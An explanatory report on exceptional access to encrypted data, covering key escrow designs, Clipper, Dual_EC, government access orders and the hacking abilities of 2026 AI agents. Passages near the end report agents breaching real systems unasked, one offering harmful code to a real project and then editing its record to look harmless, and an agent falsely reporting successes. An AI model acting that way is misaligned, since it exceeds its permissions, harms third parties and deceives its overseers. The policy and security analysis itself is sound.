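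Splitting the master key makes a theft less likely. Suppose a spy service has a one in ten chance of stealing any particular secret within ten years. If three separate bodies each hold a piece of the key, and all three pieces are necessary, the chance that the service steals the whole key is one in a thousand. That assumes the three thefts are independent, but the bodies might use the same equipment, or the spies might tamper with the computer that combines the pieces. If one body loses its piece, the police can never use the key again. A system that needs only two of the three pieces avoids this problem, but raises the chance of theft to about one in 36. In either system, a thief who succeeds can still read everyone's messages.

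If each phone has its own key, a thief who steals one key can read only that phone. But somebody has to store all the keys, and if they are in one database, copying it is as damaging as stealing a master key. Microsoft already keeps something similar, because Windows lets customers save the recovery key for an encrypted disk to their Microsoft account. Microsoft acknowledged in January 2026 that it gives customers' keys to the authorities when the law requires it, according to *VoidLink*, an episode of a security podcast (Gibson and Laporte, 2026). Some designs avoid the database by keeping the escrowed secret on the phone itself, so that a thief needs the phone as well as a key.

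### The case against built-in access

The best-known case against exceptional access is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and twelve other computer scientists and security experts. Several of the fifteen had taken part in the same debate in the 1990s.

One objection to exceptional access is that it would undo recent improvements in security. Modern messaging apps use forward secrecy, which means they keep changing keys and delete the old ones. Someone who steals a phone's keys today can't use them to read last year's messages. A second copy of each data key, encrypted to an authority's long-lived key, would remove that protection, because the authority's key would open every message anyone had recorded since the system began.

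They also object that exceptional access makes software more complicated. Encryption is already hard to build correctly when only two people need access. Adding a third party requires extra code and procedures, such as checking warrants and authorising staff, and each addition can contain mistakes. No government had published a detailed design, so the critics could not say which mistakes would occur. That makes their objection difficult to test, but both the Athens case and the weaknesses the NSA reportedly found in CALEA-compliant switches are consistent with it.

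Their third objection is that the keys would attract the world's best-equipped thieves. They pointed to the then-recent theft of millions of US government personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. The FBI is a more obvious candidate to hold the keys, and its losses in 2026 support the same objection. However, the network that intruders entered in February was unclassified, and a government would presumably guard a master key much more closely.

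*Keys Under Doormats* also asks which governments would get access. If an American company builds a way in for the FBI, then China, India and Saudi Arabia can demand to use it as a condition of doing business. The company would have to refuse some of them or let each government decide whose messages to read. *Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later*, a legal paper whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Crypto-Gram* (2026), calls a version of this the "least trusted country problem". If many countries have access to a global service, the country that protects its access worst limits how safe every user can be.

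### Designs that need the phone in hand

Supporters of exceptional access answered with more specific designs. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect of Microsoft, promoted a design for unlocking phones. Each phone would encrypt its own passcode with the manufacturer's public key and store the result. Police who had seized the phone and obtained a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it in a heavily guarded vault and return it. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently disable it, which would preserve the evidence and prevent the police from secretly returning the phone to keep watching its owner.

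Ozzie argued that companies already guard equally dangerous secrets. iPhones trust software updates signed with Apple's secret key, so a thief who had the key could write a malicious update that iPhones would accept. No theft of this key is publicly known, which is evidence that a company can protect a key for years.

Ozzie's critics, including several who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, replied that a key for signing updates is used differently from a key for decrypting phones. A company signs updates fairly rarely, and a small group of trusted staff can do it. A decryption vault might receive thousands of requests a year, some of them urgent, from police forces the company has never dealt with. Staff who handle fake emergency requests face a similar problem. A malicious update also leaves evidence on the phones that install it, whereas someone who decrypts stolen passcodes in private leaves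 none. Soon after Ozzie presented the design, the computer scientist Eran Tromer showed how an attacker could use it to get the passcode of a phone other than the one the police meant to unlock. Designers might well have fixed that flaw, but it supports the complaint about complexity.

Companies also have a worse record of keeping keys safe than Apple's example suggests. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of American officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that the hackers had got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and that Microsoft did not know how they had obtained the key. The key was one of Microsoft's most sensitive secrets, and the State Department noticed the intrusion before the company did.

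Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reduce the reliance on any vault. His paper *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018) proposed that a phone store its own passcode in a protected component. The component would release the passcode only to someone who had the manufacturer's authorisation for that specific phone and had physically held it for a set time, such as three days. A thief who stole every authorisation code would still have to collect the phones one by one. The delay would also make it hard to unlock a phone secretly, such as during a border check.

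Such designs, like forensic extraction tools, would be of little use to an AI agent without a human accomplice. Governments would still pose a risk, because a police force that can seize people's phones at will, as in Serbia, already has the physical access that the thief lacks. These designs also don't help police who want to read messages as people send them.

### Adding a silent participant

The most discussed proposal for live conversations came from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), they suggested that a messaging company with a warrant could add a police key to a suspect's conversation and suppress the notice that someone had joined. The company could do this because it already runs the directory that phones use to look up each person's keys.

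This design has no master key, and forward secrecy still protects messages sent before the tap began, so the police cannot read them. Levy and Robinson compared their idea to the way police tap an ordinary phone call, and it carries similar risks. The hiding feature, like a carrier's wiretap function, would have to work on any user. Somebody who took control of the directory could then use it against anyone, much as the Athens intruders used Vodafone's exchanges.

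### Do the police need it?

Police argue from both principle and results. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) sets out the argument from principle, which is that courts have always been able to authorise access to information and technology should not change this. A warrant already lets police search a bedroom or open a safe, so an unreadable phone is an exception that no legislature voted for. On this view, technology companies have made a decision that belongs to the public. The security experts' evidence doesn't refute this argument, because a society could decide to accept a greater risk of theft in return for solving more crimes.

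There is less evidence about how encryption affects the outcome of investigations. Encryption defeats most of the American wiretaps that encounter it, but the court statistics don't show how many investigations failed because of it. Investigators may have had informants, location data or a seized phone. The FBI used to say that it had been unable to open almost 7,800 phones in 2017, until The Washington Post reported in May 2018 that the real number was much lower. Preneel, a cryptographer who opposes built-in access, describes the data supporting the case for it as limited, and the FBI's error makes that hard to dispute.

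Police have also had major successes without a key. Between 2020 and 2023, European police got into EncroChat, Sky ECC and Exclu, three encrypted phone and messaging services popular with organised criminals. These cases show that hacking can reach encrypted conversations, and that serious criminals will pay for specialist services, which might ignore a law requiring a key even if WhatsApp obeyed it. But many criminals are careless and use whatever app is already on their phones, so such a law would still catch some of them.

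*Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later* adds that end-to-end encryption blocks less than people assume. The paper distinguishes five ways the technology works in practice, each with different consequences for police. It also reaffirms a claim from the same researchers' earlier work that this is a "golden age of surveillance", because so much data now exists that investigators could never have collected before. More data overall does little to help a detective who needs one particular conversation, but it weakens the claim that police are "going dark", the FBI's phrase for losing access.

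The fullest attempt at a neutral account is *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine that included a former Justice Department official and Susan Landau. The committee did not recommend for or against exceptional access. It accepted that adding access weakens security and that leaving it out hampers investigations, each to some degree. It listed questions for judging any proposal, such as how well it would work, how much it would harm security and what it would mean for human rights. Both sides have cited the report, though only supporters of access needed a concession from the committee. It took ideas such as Ozzie's and Savage's seriously enough to describe them but did not conclude that any was safe.

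### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the public argument is about whether a safe backdoor is possible, but experts disagree about this less than they seem to. Few cryptographers think it is impossible to protect a key at all, and serious supporters of access rarely claim that it would have no drawbacks.

They disagree more about what to compare exceptional access with. Any escrowed key is a loss compared with a phone that only its owner can open, but a guarded key that leaves a record of each use might be safer than a market in exploits that end up with criminals, as Coruna did. Opponents reply that governments would probably want both the key and the exploits, since a state with a key to WhatsApp would still want to hack phones for location data, for foreign targets and for apps without a key. That seems right, so exceptional access should count mostly as an extra risk, with some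 reduction in hacking.

They also disagree about which data is in question. A seized phone gives the police one person's data and requires a physical search, which is why the Carnegie working group was willing to keep discussing access to phones but not to messages in transit. Access to messages in transit works remotely and on any number of people. An argument for one kind of access is therefore weak support for the other, although politicians often speak of "encryption" as if the two were the same.

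Some cryptographers are trying to design access that would at least reveal abuse. In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer required each use to leave public evidence that a court had approved it. They could build this from fairly standard parts if the police only wanted messages sent after the warrant, but access to older messages seemed to need a kind of encryption that nobody can yet use in practice.

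Success in this research might not end the dispute. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, argues that people who defend encryption only on security grounds would have little to say against a secure access system. He points out that the fundamental objections to Apple's 2021 plan to scan users' photographs on their own phones went beyond security. Someone who thinks people are entitled to private conversations will object even to a key that cannot be stolen.

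### Clipper and Dual_EC

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the NSA had designed. Each chip had its own secret key, split between two government bodies. With every call, the chip sent a short block of data containing an encrypted copy of the call's key, which the police could unlock once they had both halves of the chip's key. A receiving chip would not work unless the block's checksum, a number computed from the rest of the block, was correct.

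Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, found in 1994 that the checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until the receiving chip accepted one. He estimated that this would take about 42 minutes on his equipment. The two callers could then use the strong government-designed encryption, but the block would be useless to the police.

The flaw Blaze found let criminals avoid escrow, which defeated the chip's purpose, but it did not expose anyone's calls to thieves. Nobody reported a theft of the split keys, but few people bought the devices, so Clipper never tested whether the government could guard keys in large numbers. The more useful lesson is that NSA specialists made a basic error in an access system and an outsider found it within months of getting the hardware. Mike McConnell, who ran the NSA at the time, co-wrote a 2015 article opposing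 a new mandate, arguing that widespread strong encryption served the country better.

The Dual_EC affair is closer to the danger that *Keys Under Doormats* describes. Encryption needs random numbers that outsiders can't guess. In 2006 the US standards institute NIST approved a generator called Dual_EC, which the NSA had promoted. The standard fixed two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve that cryptographers use to build keys. Anyone who knew a number d such that P = dQ could use a little of the generator's output to calculate its next internal state and predict everything that followed. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. Nobody can feasibly work out d from P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have picked d first. Documents that Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the generator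 the following year.

Juniper, an American company, used Dual_EC in its firewalls but chose its own value for Q. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced that value with another. Juniper discovered and announced the change only in December 2015. Checkoway and colleagues (2016) showed in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that anyone who knew the secret behind the new value could have decrypted traffic that customers believed was private. The intruders had to write almost no code because the weakness was already there. Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing people involved in Juniper's investigation, that the intruders were Chinese state-backed hackers.

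The Juniper affair is a strong precedent for intruders taking over a backdoor, although it differs from a lawful access system. No statute required Dual_EC, no judge supervised it, and there is no proof that the NSA could use the version in Juniper's firewalls before the intruders changed it. A published access system would also get more scrutiny. But splitting the NSA's secret among several holders would not have stopped the intruders, because they replaced it with their own rather than stealing it. An attacker who could change an authority's public key in a messaging app could do the same.

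### The seeds that turned out to be ordinary

Dual_EC led many people to suspect other cryptography connected with the NSA. The most important case was a set of elliptic curves in a US standard from 2000, which much of the internet still uses. The NSA had produced each curve from a "seed", a long number that it never explained. A mathematical function turned the seed into the curve, so nobody could pick a weak curve directly. But someone who secretly knew of a weakness in some curves could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

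On 16 October 2026, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, Anthropic announced that one of its internal AI models had worked out in under half an hour where the curves' seeds came from. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Human researchers had been looking for a joke phrase because an NSA employee had remembered one. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result.

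A seed from an ordinary generator leaves much less room for a deliberate choice, so a backdoor in these curves is now much less plausible. The finding does not apply to Dual_EC, whose mathematics allows for a secret and whose design an attacker did exploit. It does show that an unexplained number from an intelligence agency is weak evidence of a backdoor, and that a government can lose decades of trust by failing to explain an innocent choice. That is awkward for any agency that now asks people to trust it with a key.

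### Calculating a key instead of stealing it

All the designs above assume that a thief must get hold of the private key. That assumption became less secure in December 2026, when the NSA told operators of US national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. Besides quantum computing, the NSA cited AI companies' disclosure of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

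*Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government their models were progressing far faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. OpenAI and Anthropic then issued a joint statement confirming the weaknesses and saying that these posed no immediate threat.

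Discoveries like these would matter more for a master key than for ordinary keys. The public half of an authority's key has to be on every phone, where anyone can copy it. If an attacker can calculate the private half from it, keeping the private half in a vault or splitting it into pieces won't help. The cost of the calculation normally gives some protection, but less to a master key. No spy service would spend a billion dollars on computing to read one person's messages, but it might well spend that to read a country's.

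A government could use a post-quantum method for its master key. Schneier was surprised by how urgently the NSA advised adopting such methods, because they are all relatively new and cryptographers trust methods that have survived decades of attack. Switching would also come too late to protect messages already recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Ordinary encrypted messages have the same problem, but an attacker would have to break them one conversation at a time.

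### What governments now demand

The most aggressive known demand came from Britain. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the government issue a secret "technical capability notice" that makes a company change how its system works. In January 2025 the government ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. The Washington Post, which revealed the order, reported that it required a blanket capability, not just help with particular accounts. Green's *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K* (2025) explains that the law doesn't clearly distinguish British customers from others, so one government could have determined the level of security for Apple's users everywhere.

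Apple responded by withdrawing the encrypted backup feature from new British users on 21 February 2025. Apple could therefore read their backups and give them to police who had an ordinary warrant, without any master key. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the order. The Financial Times reported in October that the government had issued another, limited to British users. The narrower order would address the objection that the first covered other countries' citizens, but Apple would still have to build the access, so the security problem would remain.

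The European Union has been slower and vaguer. Besides the technology roadmap on encryption, the Commission's June 2025 plan proposes giving Europol, the EU's police agency, better means of decrypting data from 2030. The Commission has left open both better decryption of seized devices and access designed into apps, but only the second would need a key. Individual countries also have their own plans. In January 2026, Gibson and Laporte, who dislike the idea, discussed an Irish plan for a new interception law.

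Canada's government introduced Bill C-2 in June 2025. Part of it would let ministers order electronic service providers to build and maintain ways for the authorities to get data, and to keep the orders secret. In October 2025 the government put many of the bill's less disputed measures into a separate bill, C-12, which left out the access powers. C-2 excuses a provider from any change that would create a "systemic vulnerability", and Australia has had a similar exception since 2018. These clauses appear to forbid a master key, but a government could argue that a carefully guarded one is not a vulnerability. Whoever interprets the phrase, rather than parliament, would then settle the dispute, possibly in secret.

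SecurityWeek's *Encryption Backdoors* describes a general shift "from persuasion to coercion". Computer Weekly's *Privacy will be under unprecedented attack in 2026* calls the new controls more subtle than the Clipper chip. Both descriptions fit the British order, which required no new chip and was meant to stay secret.

Broad limits on encryption would conflict with other laws. *Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later* notes that companies' tools for remote work and server management also use end-to-end encryption, and that US and EU law now require a security approach that depends on it. Legislators could exempt these uses and regulate only messaging apps, but they would then have to define what counts as a messaging app.

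### Matthew Green's warning

In August 2026 Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, argued that AI could make governments' demands for access to encrypted data much stronger. His argument begins with an informal truce. In 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, complained that police were "going dark" because of encryption, but encryption still spread to most people's phones and messages. Police coped by hacking the devices with exploits they bought or developed, so governments had less reason to force companies to build in access, according to Begeek's *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), a French account of Green's argument and the responses to it.

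The truce depends on a supply of flaws. Ofonagoro (2026) explains in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that this supply may shrink if technology companies use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone can exploit them, even though the encryption itself has not changed. Green thought that major software might run out of remotely exploitable flaws within about two years. Police and spies would then lose much of their access and press legislators for backdoors to replace it. He warned that these backdoors would weaken a country's own systems just as it was finally learning to defend them, but he offered no plan to prevent this.

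*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the public count of software flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. That count covers all kinds of software, however, and most flaws are no use for breaking into a phone. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws remain in iOS and Android, which is the number that matters to the police. Green's prediction could plausibly come true first in these systems, because Apple and Google control the code, can afford to search all of it and can send fixes to most users quickly.

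### Will the flaws run out?

People who find flaws for a living are divided. Begeek reports that Luna Tong, who used to work for two companies that developed exploits for governments, agrees with Green and expects a brief gold rush. But three people still in the trade and one who had left it thought that AI would only find the easy flaws sooner, leaving the complex ones that governments pay most for. Hamid Kashfi, founder of the security company DarkCell, guessed that for every flaw AI finds and reports there are about 20 that it doesn't. Kashfi also works for Xbow, which sells AI that looks for flaws, so he knows what such tools can do but also has a reason to say that plenty of work remains. His ratio may not hold as the models improve.

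Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, gives a reason to think that some flaws will persist however good the models are. Some mistakes are obvious from the code, but recognising others requires knowing what the software is for and who should be allowed to do what, and nobody writes that down completely. Modern programs also rely on other organisations' systems, whose code the programs' developers can't inspect. This argument is persuasive for large business systems, but less so for the memory errors and similar faults in phone operating systems that many exploits have relied on, because a correct program is easier to define there.

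Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation thinks attackers currently have the advantage, partly because people are using AI to write careless new code. She adds that finding more flaws doesn't mean fixing them faster. She still expects governments to ask for exceptional access again. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, expects the same once flaws become really hard to find. She thinks phones and laptops are still far from that point, and doesn't expect a real turning point until after the next US presidential election, in 2028. Her forecast is similar to Green's but somewhat later.

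Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, which buys exploits and sells access, told reporters that no state will give up surveillance, and called exploiting flaws the most democratic system available. He benefits if governments see his product as the alternative to backdoors. His claim that states will not give up surveillance is still plausible, and it is the part of Green's argument that critics have disputed least.

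Police hacking still worked in late 2026. In October, Schneier on Security (2026) relayed a 404 Media report that Magnet Forensics, the maker of GrayKey, had found a way round an iPhone feature that restarts the phone after 72 hours without use, which makes its data harder to extract. The tool is for seized phones, so this is weak evidence about remote exploits. Two researchers interviewed for the report that Begeek summarised were more worried about new protections built into phones than about AI. If they are right, hacking could become much harder even without AI finding the last flaws.

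The British order does not fit the idea of a truce, because Britain demanded access to Apple's backups in January 2025, when exploits were still plentiful and Coruna was in use. A built-in capability costs the police less than hacking and covers everyone rather than one target at a time, so some governments will want it whether or not hacking works. A shortage of exploits would probably have more effect in the United States, where Congress has not required exceptional access and agencies have been able to buy tools instead. If Green is right, Congress would face the strongest police case for a master key since Clipper, when AI had made such a key harder to protect.

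## Could AI agents break into these systems?

In tests, the strongest AI agents of late 2026 can break into a fairly well-defended company network without human help. Attackers have also used agents against several governments. The tests simulate office networks, not telephone networks, so their relevance to lawful access depends on whether agents now have the skills and kinds of access that earlier intruders relied on.

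### Tests of the newest models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its safety report for the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on OpenAI's own scale and one that none of its earlier models had reached. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November with the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

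InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests led by human experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the kernel, or core, of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. A phone-hacking kit like Coruna needs exploits for the same two kinds of software. Separate exploits are still some way from a complete chain that works on a current phone, but finding such flaws and building exploits for them is the sort of work governments pay companies like Trenchant to do.

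An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that it did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's rating, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened, and neither phrase has a standard definition. The NSA reportedly found weaknesses in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested, which suggests that many carriers' wiretap systems are not among the most hardened targets, though they ought to be.

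The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to take over. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, models the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers gave it stronger security than an earlier range and planted no route into it. An agent could therefore succeed only through an unintended weakness.

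GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 a run, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 attempts.

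Conditions on the range favoured the attacker in some ways. The network was smaller than a typical company's, no security team was watching it, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. A setup error also let the models reach some internal resources that AISI had meant to block, though neither model obtained any login details. Twelve successes on one network are also stronger evidence of reliability on that network than of how many others the models could break into. Even so, AISI observed both models forming and testing their own hypotheses and writing their own tools, which an agent would also have to do on an unfamiliar telephone system.

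### Claude Mythos Preview and the months after it

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 3* of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find zero-day flaws in both open-source and closed-source software with very little human direction, and write code that showed the flaws were exploitable. Anthropic gave access only to vetted partners, including companies that maintain critical software. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. That total doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used, and Mozilla could fix them.

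AISI also tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

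The Last Ones was much easier than Zero Energy because AISI had built it as a small, weakly defended network. AISI also said it had explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack and had given it access to the network, as quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Anyone attacking a carrier would also have to gain that initial access.

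Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some people had thought the excitement about the model was overdone, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests, but Epoch found that many of those tests had become too easy to separate the best models. The index is better evidence of how well a model exploits flaws than of how well it finds them, because most of the benchmarks measure exploitation and hardly any cleanly measure discovery.

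Other models caught up quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Anthropic's next model scored 78% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* adds that Astra scored only 42.4% on a second test, ExploitGym. The perfect score therefore probably reflects the limits of ExploitBench as much as the model's ability. Results on the two AISI ranges are a better measure of the pace. In April the best model completed an attack on a weak network 3 times in 10, and by December the best model completed one on a stronger network every time.

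People with little skill in using these models can partly make up for it by buying more computation. In AISI's tests of models released up to February 2026, giving an agent ten times as much computation improved its results by up to 59%, and the person running it did not need any particular expertise.

### Attacks on governments

For much of 2026, the capabilities shown in tests were not yet evident in real attacks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

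*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC traced many of these incidents to software frameworks that let an AI model operate hacking tools by itself. Developers built these frameworks for authorised security testing. The one receiving the most attention is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. Attackers can run such frameworks with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

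On 30 November, the Canadian government announced that over several weeks it had detected unauthorised activity in its networks, apparently involving AI tools. Five days earlier, its foreign ministry had discovered a breach of the system that issues export permits for controlled goods, including firearms and nuclear technology. The ministry took the system offline and restored it that Saturday. On 1 December, the government confirmed that the attackers had stolen data (Scripps News, *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack*, 2026).

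British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that a hack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI. *Governments of Canada and the U.K Become the Latest Targets* (Wright, 2026) reports that Burnham did not think any personal data had leaked. But the government had taken down online pension and benefit services as a precaution, leaving millions of people without access.

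Both governments said only that the attacks appeared to involve AI, and it is hard to tell how much of the work the AI did. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said that many of the weaknesses involved in such attacks are well known and that AI helps attackers "find and use them more quickly", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Canada AI-Enabled Cyberattack on Government Networks* (2026). The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit were new. So the public evidence from real attacks is mostly about speed and thoroughness, while the evidence that agents can discover new ways to break in comes mainly from tests.

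AI agents have also broken into real systems without being asked to. Wright reports that OpenAI agents breached an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June 2026 and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents show that an agent can get into some real organisations' systems without a skilled person choosing the target or directing the attack.

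### The espionage campaign of 2025 and the Cathedral intrusion

State-backed hackers were using agents before any of these models existed. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in mainly for important decisions. The hackers got into only a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes reported false successes, so people still had to check its work.

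Anthropic's estimate is probably the best available, but Anthropic could see what the hackers did with Claude more easily than what they did without it, so AI may have carried out a smaller share of the whole operation than it estimated. The campaign still matters for lawful access because the customer was apparently an intelligence service, and such services have gone after wiretap lists before. By late 2026 such a service could use much stronger models.

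In October 2026 Anthropic was itself the target of AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers said the agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which the company said exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights (the files that make up a model), source code or conversations. Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its programme for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

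The startup and the company it broke into agree that agents got in, although the startup sells security and has reason to make the break-in sound serious, while the company has reason to play it down. The company also knew better than most what such agents could do. The route matters for lawful access because carriers and police forces also rely on outside suppliers.

### What an agent could and could not replace

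In the Athens break-in, the scarcest resource was knowledge of the exchanges' software. An agent that can find flaws in closed-source software and write its own tools could supply some of that knowledge to people who lack it. But the agent would need a copy of the software to study, and telephone exchange software is not public, unlike Firefox, which anyone can download and have an agent study for weeks. Experimenting on a live exchange risks the kind of mistake that exposed the Athens intruders. A spy service could buy an exchange to practise on more easily than a criminal gang could, so AI probably lowers this barrier more for states.

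The Salt Typhoon hackers needed less specialised knowledge. They relied on well-known weaknesses, as the NCSC says the attackers of autumn 2026 did. Agents could probably repeat this intrusion more easily than any other case in which outsiders reached lawful access systems. The NCSC says that agents search exhaustively, and that a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". The same thoroughness would help an agent inside a carrier's network find the interception systems among thousands of other machines.

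An agent can keep trying for a long time without getting bored or needing a salary, but staying hidden is harder. The NCSC says the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be quieter. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but only slightly better at evasion, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 supports the same conclusion. AISI was running 122 trials of seven models on two ranges when an agent acted outside the test and offered harmful code to a real software project. The project's human reviewer recognised the code as harmful and rejected it. The agent then edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but its unusual data transfers set off AISI's security monitoring. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that AISI stopped the trials and isolated the affected systems within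 about an hour of noticing the transfers, and found no resulting real-world harm.

However, a noisy agent is only likely to be caught if someone is monitoring the network. AISI was watching its own agents closely, but several of the largest American carriers overlooked human hackers for months. They might overlook a fairly noisy agent too, especially in interception equipment that few employees may look at. An intruder who only wants a copy of the target list also doesn't need to stay hidden for long, because one successful visit would reveal who was under surveillance that day.

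AI helps least with attacks that require physical access. The theft from Trenchant's isolated network, the shadow phones in Athens and forensic extraction tools all required someone to be physically present. An agent could pay or deceive a person into helping, but that person might refuse or go to the police, and would be a witness. CALEA's rule that a carrier employee must take part in starting each tap is a weaker barrier, because someone who controls the software can start a tap without the employee, as the Athens intruders did at Vodafone.

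Attackers can get around some of these barriers by going through suppliers. The intruders who reached the FBI's surveillance records in February 2026 used a commercial internet vendor's infrastructure. A firm that carries out wiretaps for carriers may be smaller than they are and serve several at once, so one break-in could expose the wiretap targets of all of them. Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic through third-party software in less than a day, so this route looks like one of the more worrying ones, though it is unclear how similar that software was to anything an interception firm would run.

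AI also makes stolen data cheaper to use. Language models can transcribe, translate and search thousands of hours of speech at a small fraction of the cost of human analysts. A spy service directing an agent could therefore have reason to tap far more phones than the Athens intruders did. AI changes less for call records, which were already easy to search by computer.

Safeguards on the best models still hinder attackers. The public version of GPT-6 Astra is limited to defensive work such as reviewing code, and blocks requests to create exploits. Anthropic split its June 2026 model into Fable 5, which is for general use and blocks high-risk cyber tasks, and Mythos 5, which lacks those blocks and is only for trusted partners. These measures should keep many criminals away from the most capable systems, at least for a while. But safeguards did not stop the group that Anthropic caught in 2025,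 and they don't restrict open models that people run on their own computers. The attacks reported in autumn 2026 suggest that an agent doesn't need to be the best available to get into a government network.

### Known cases involving lawful access

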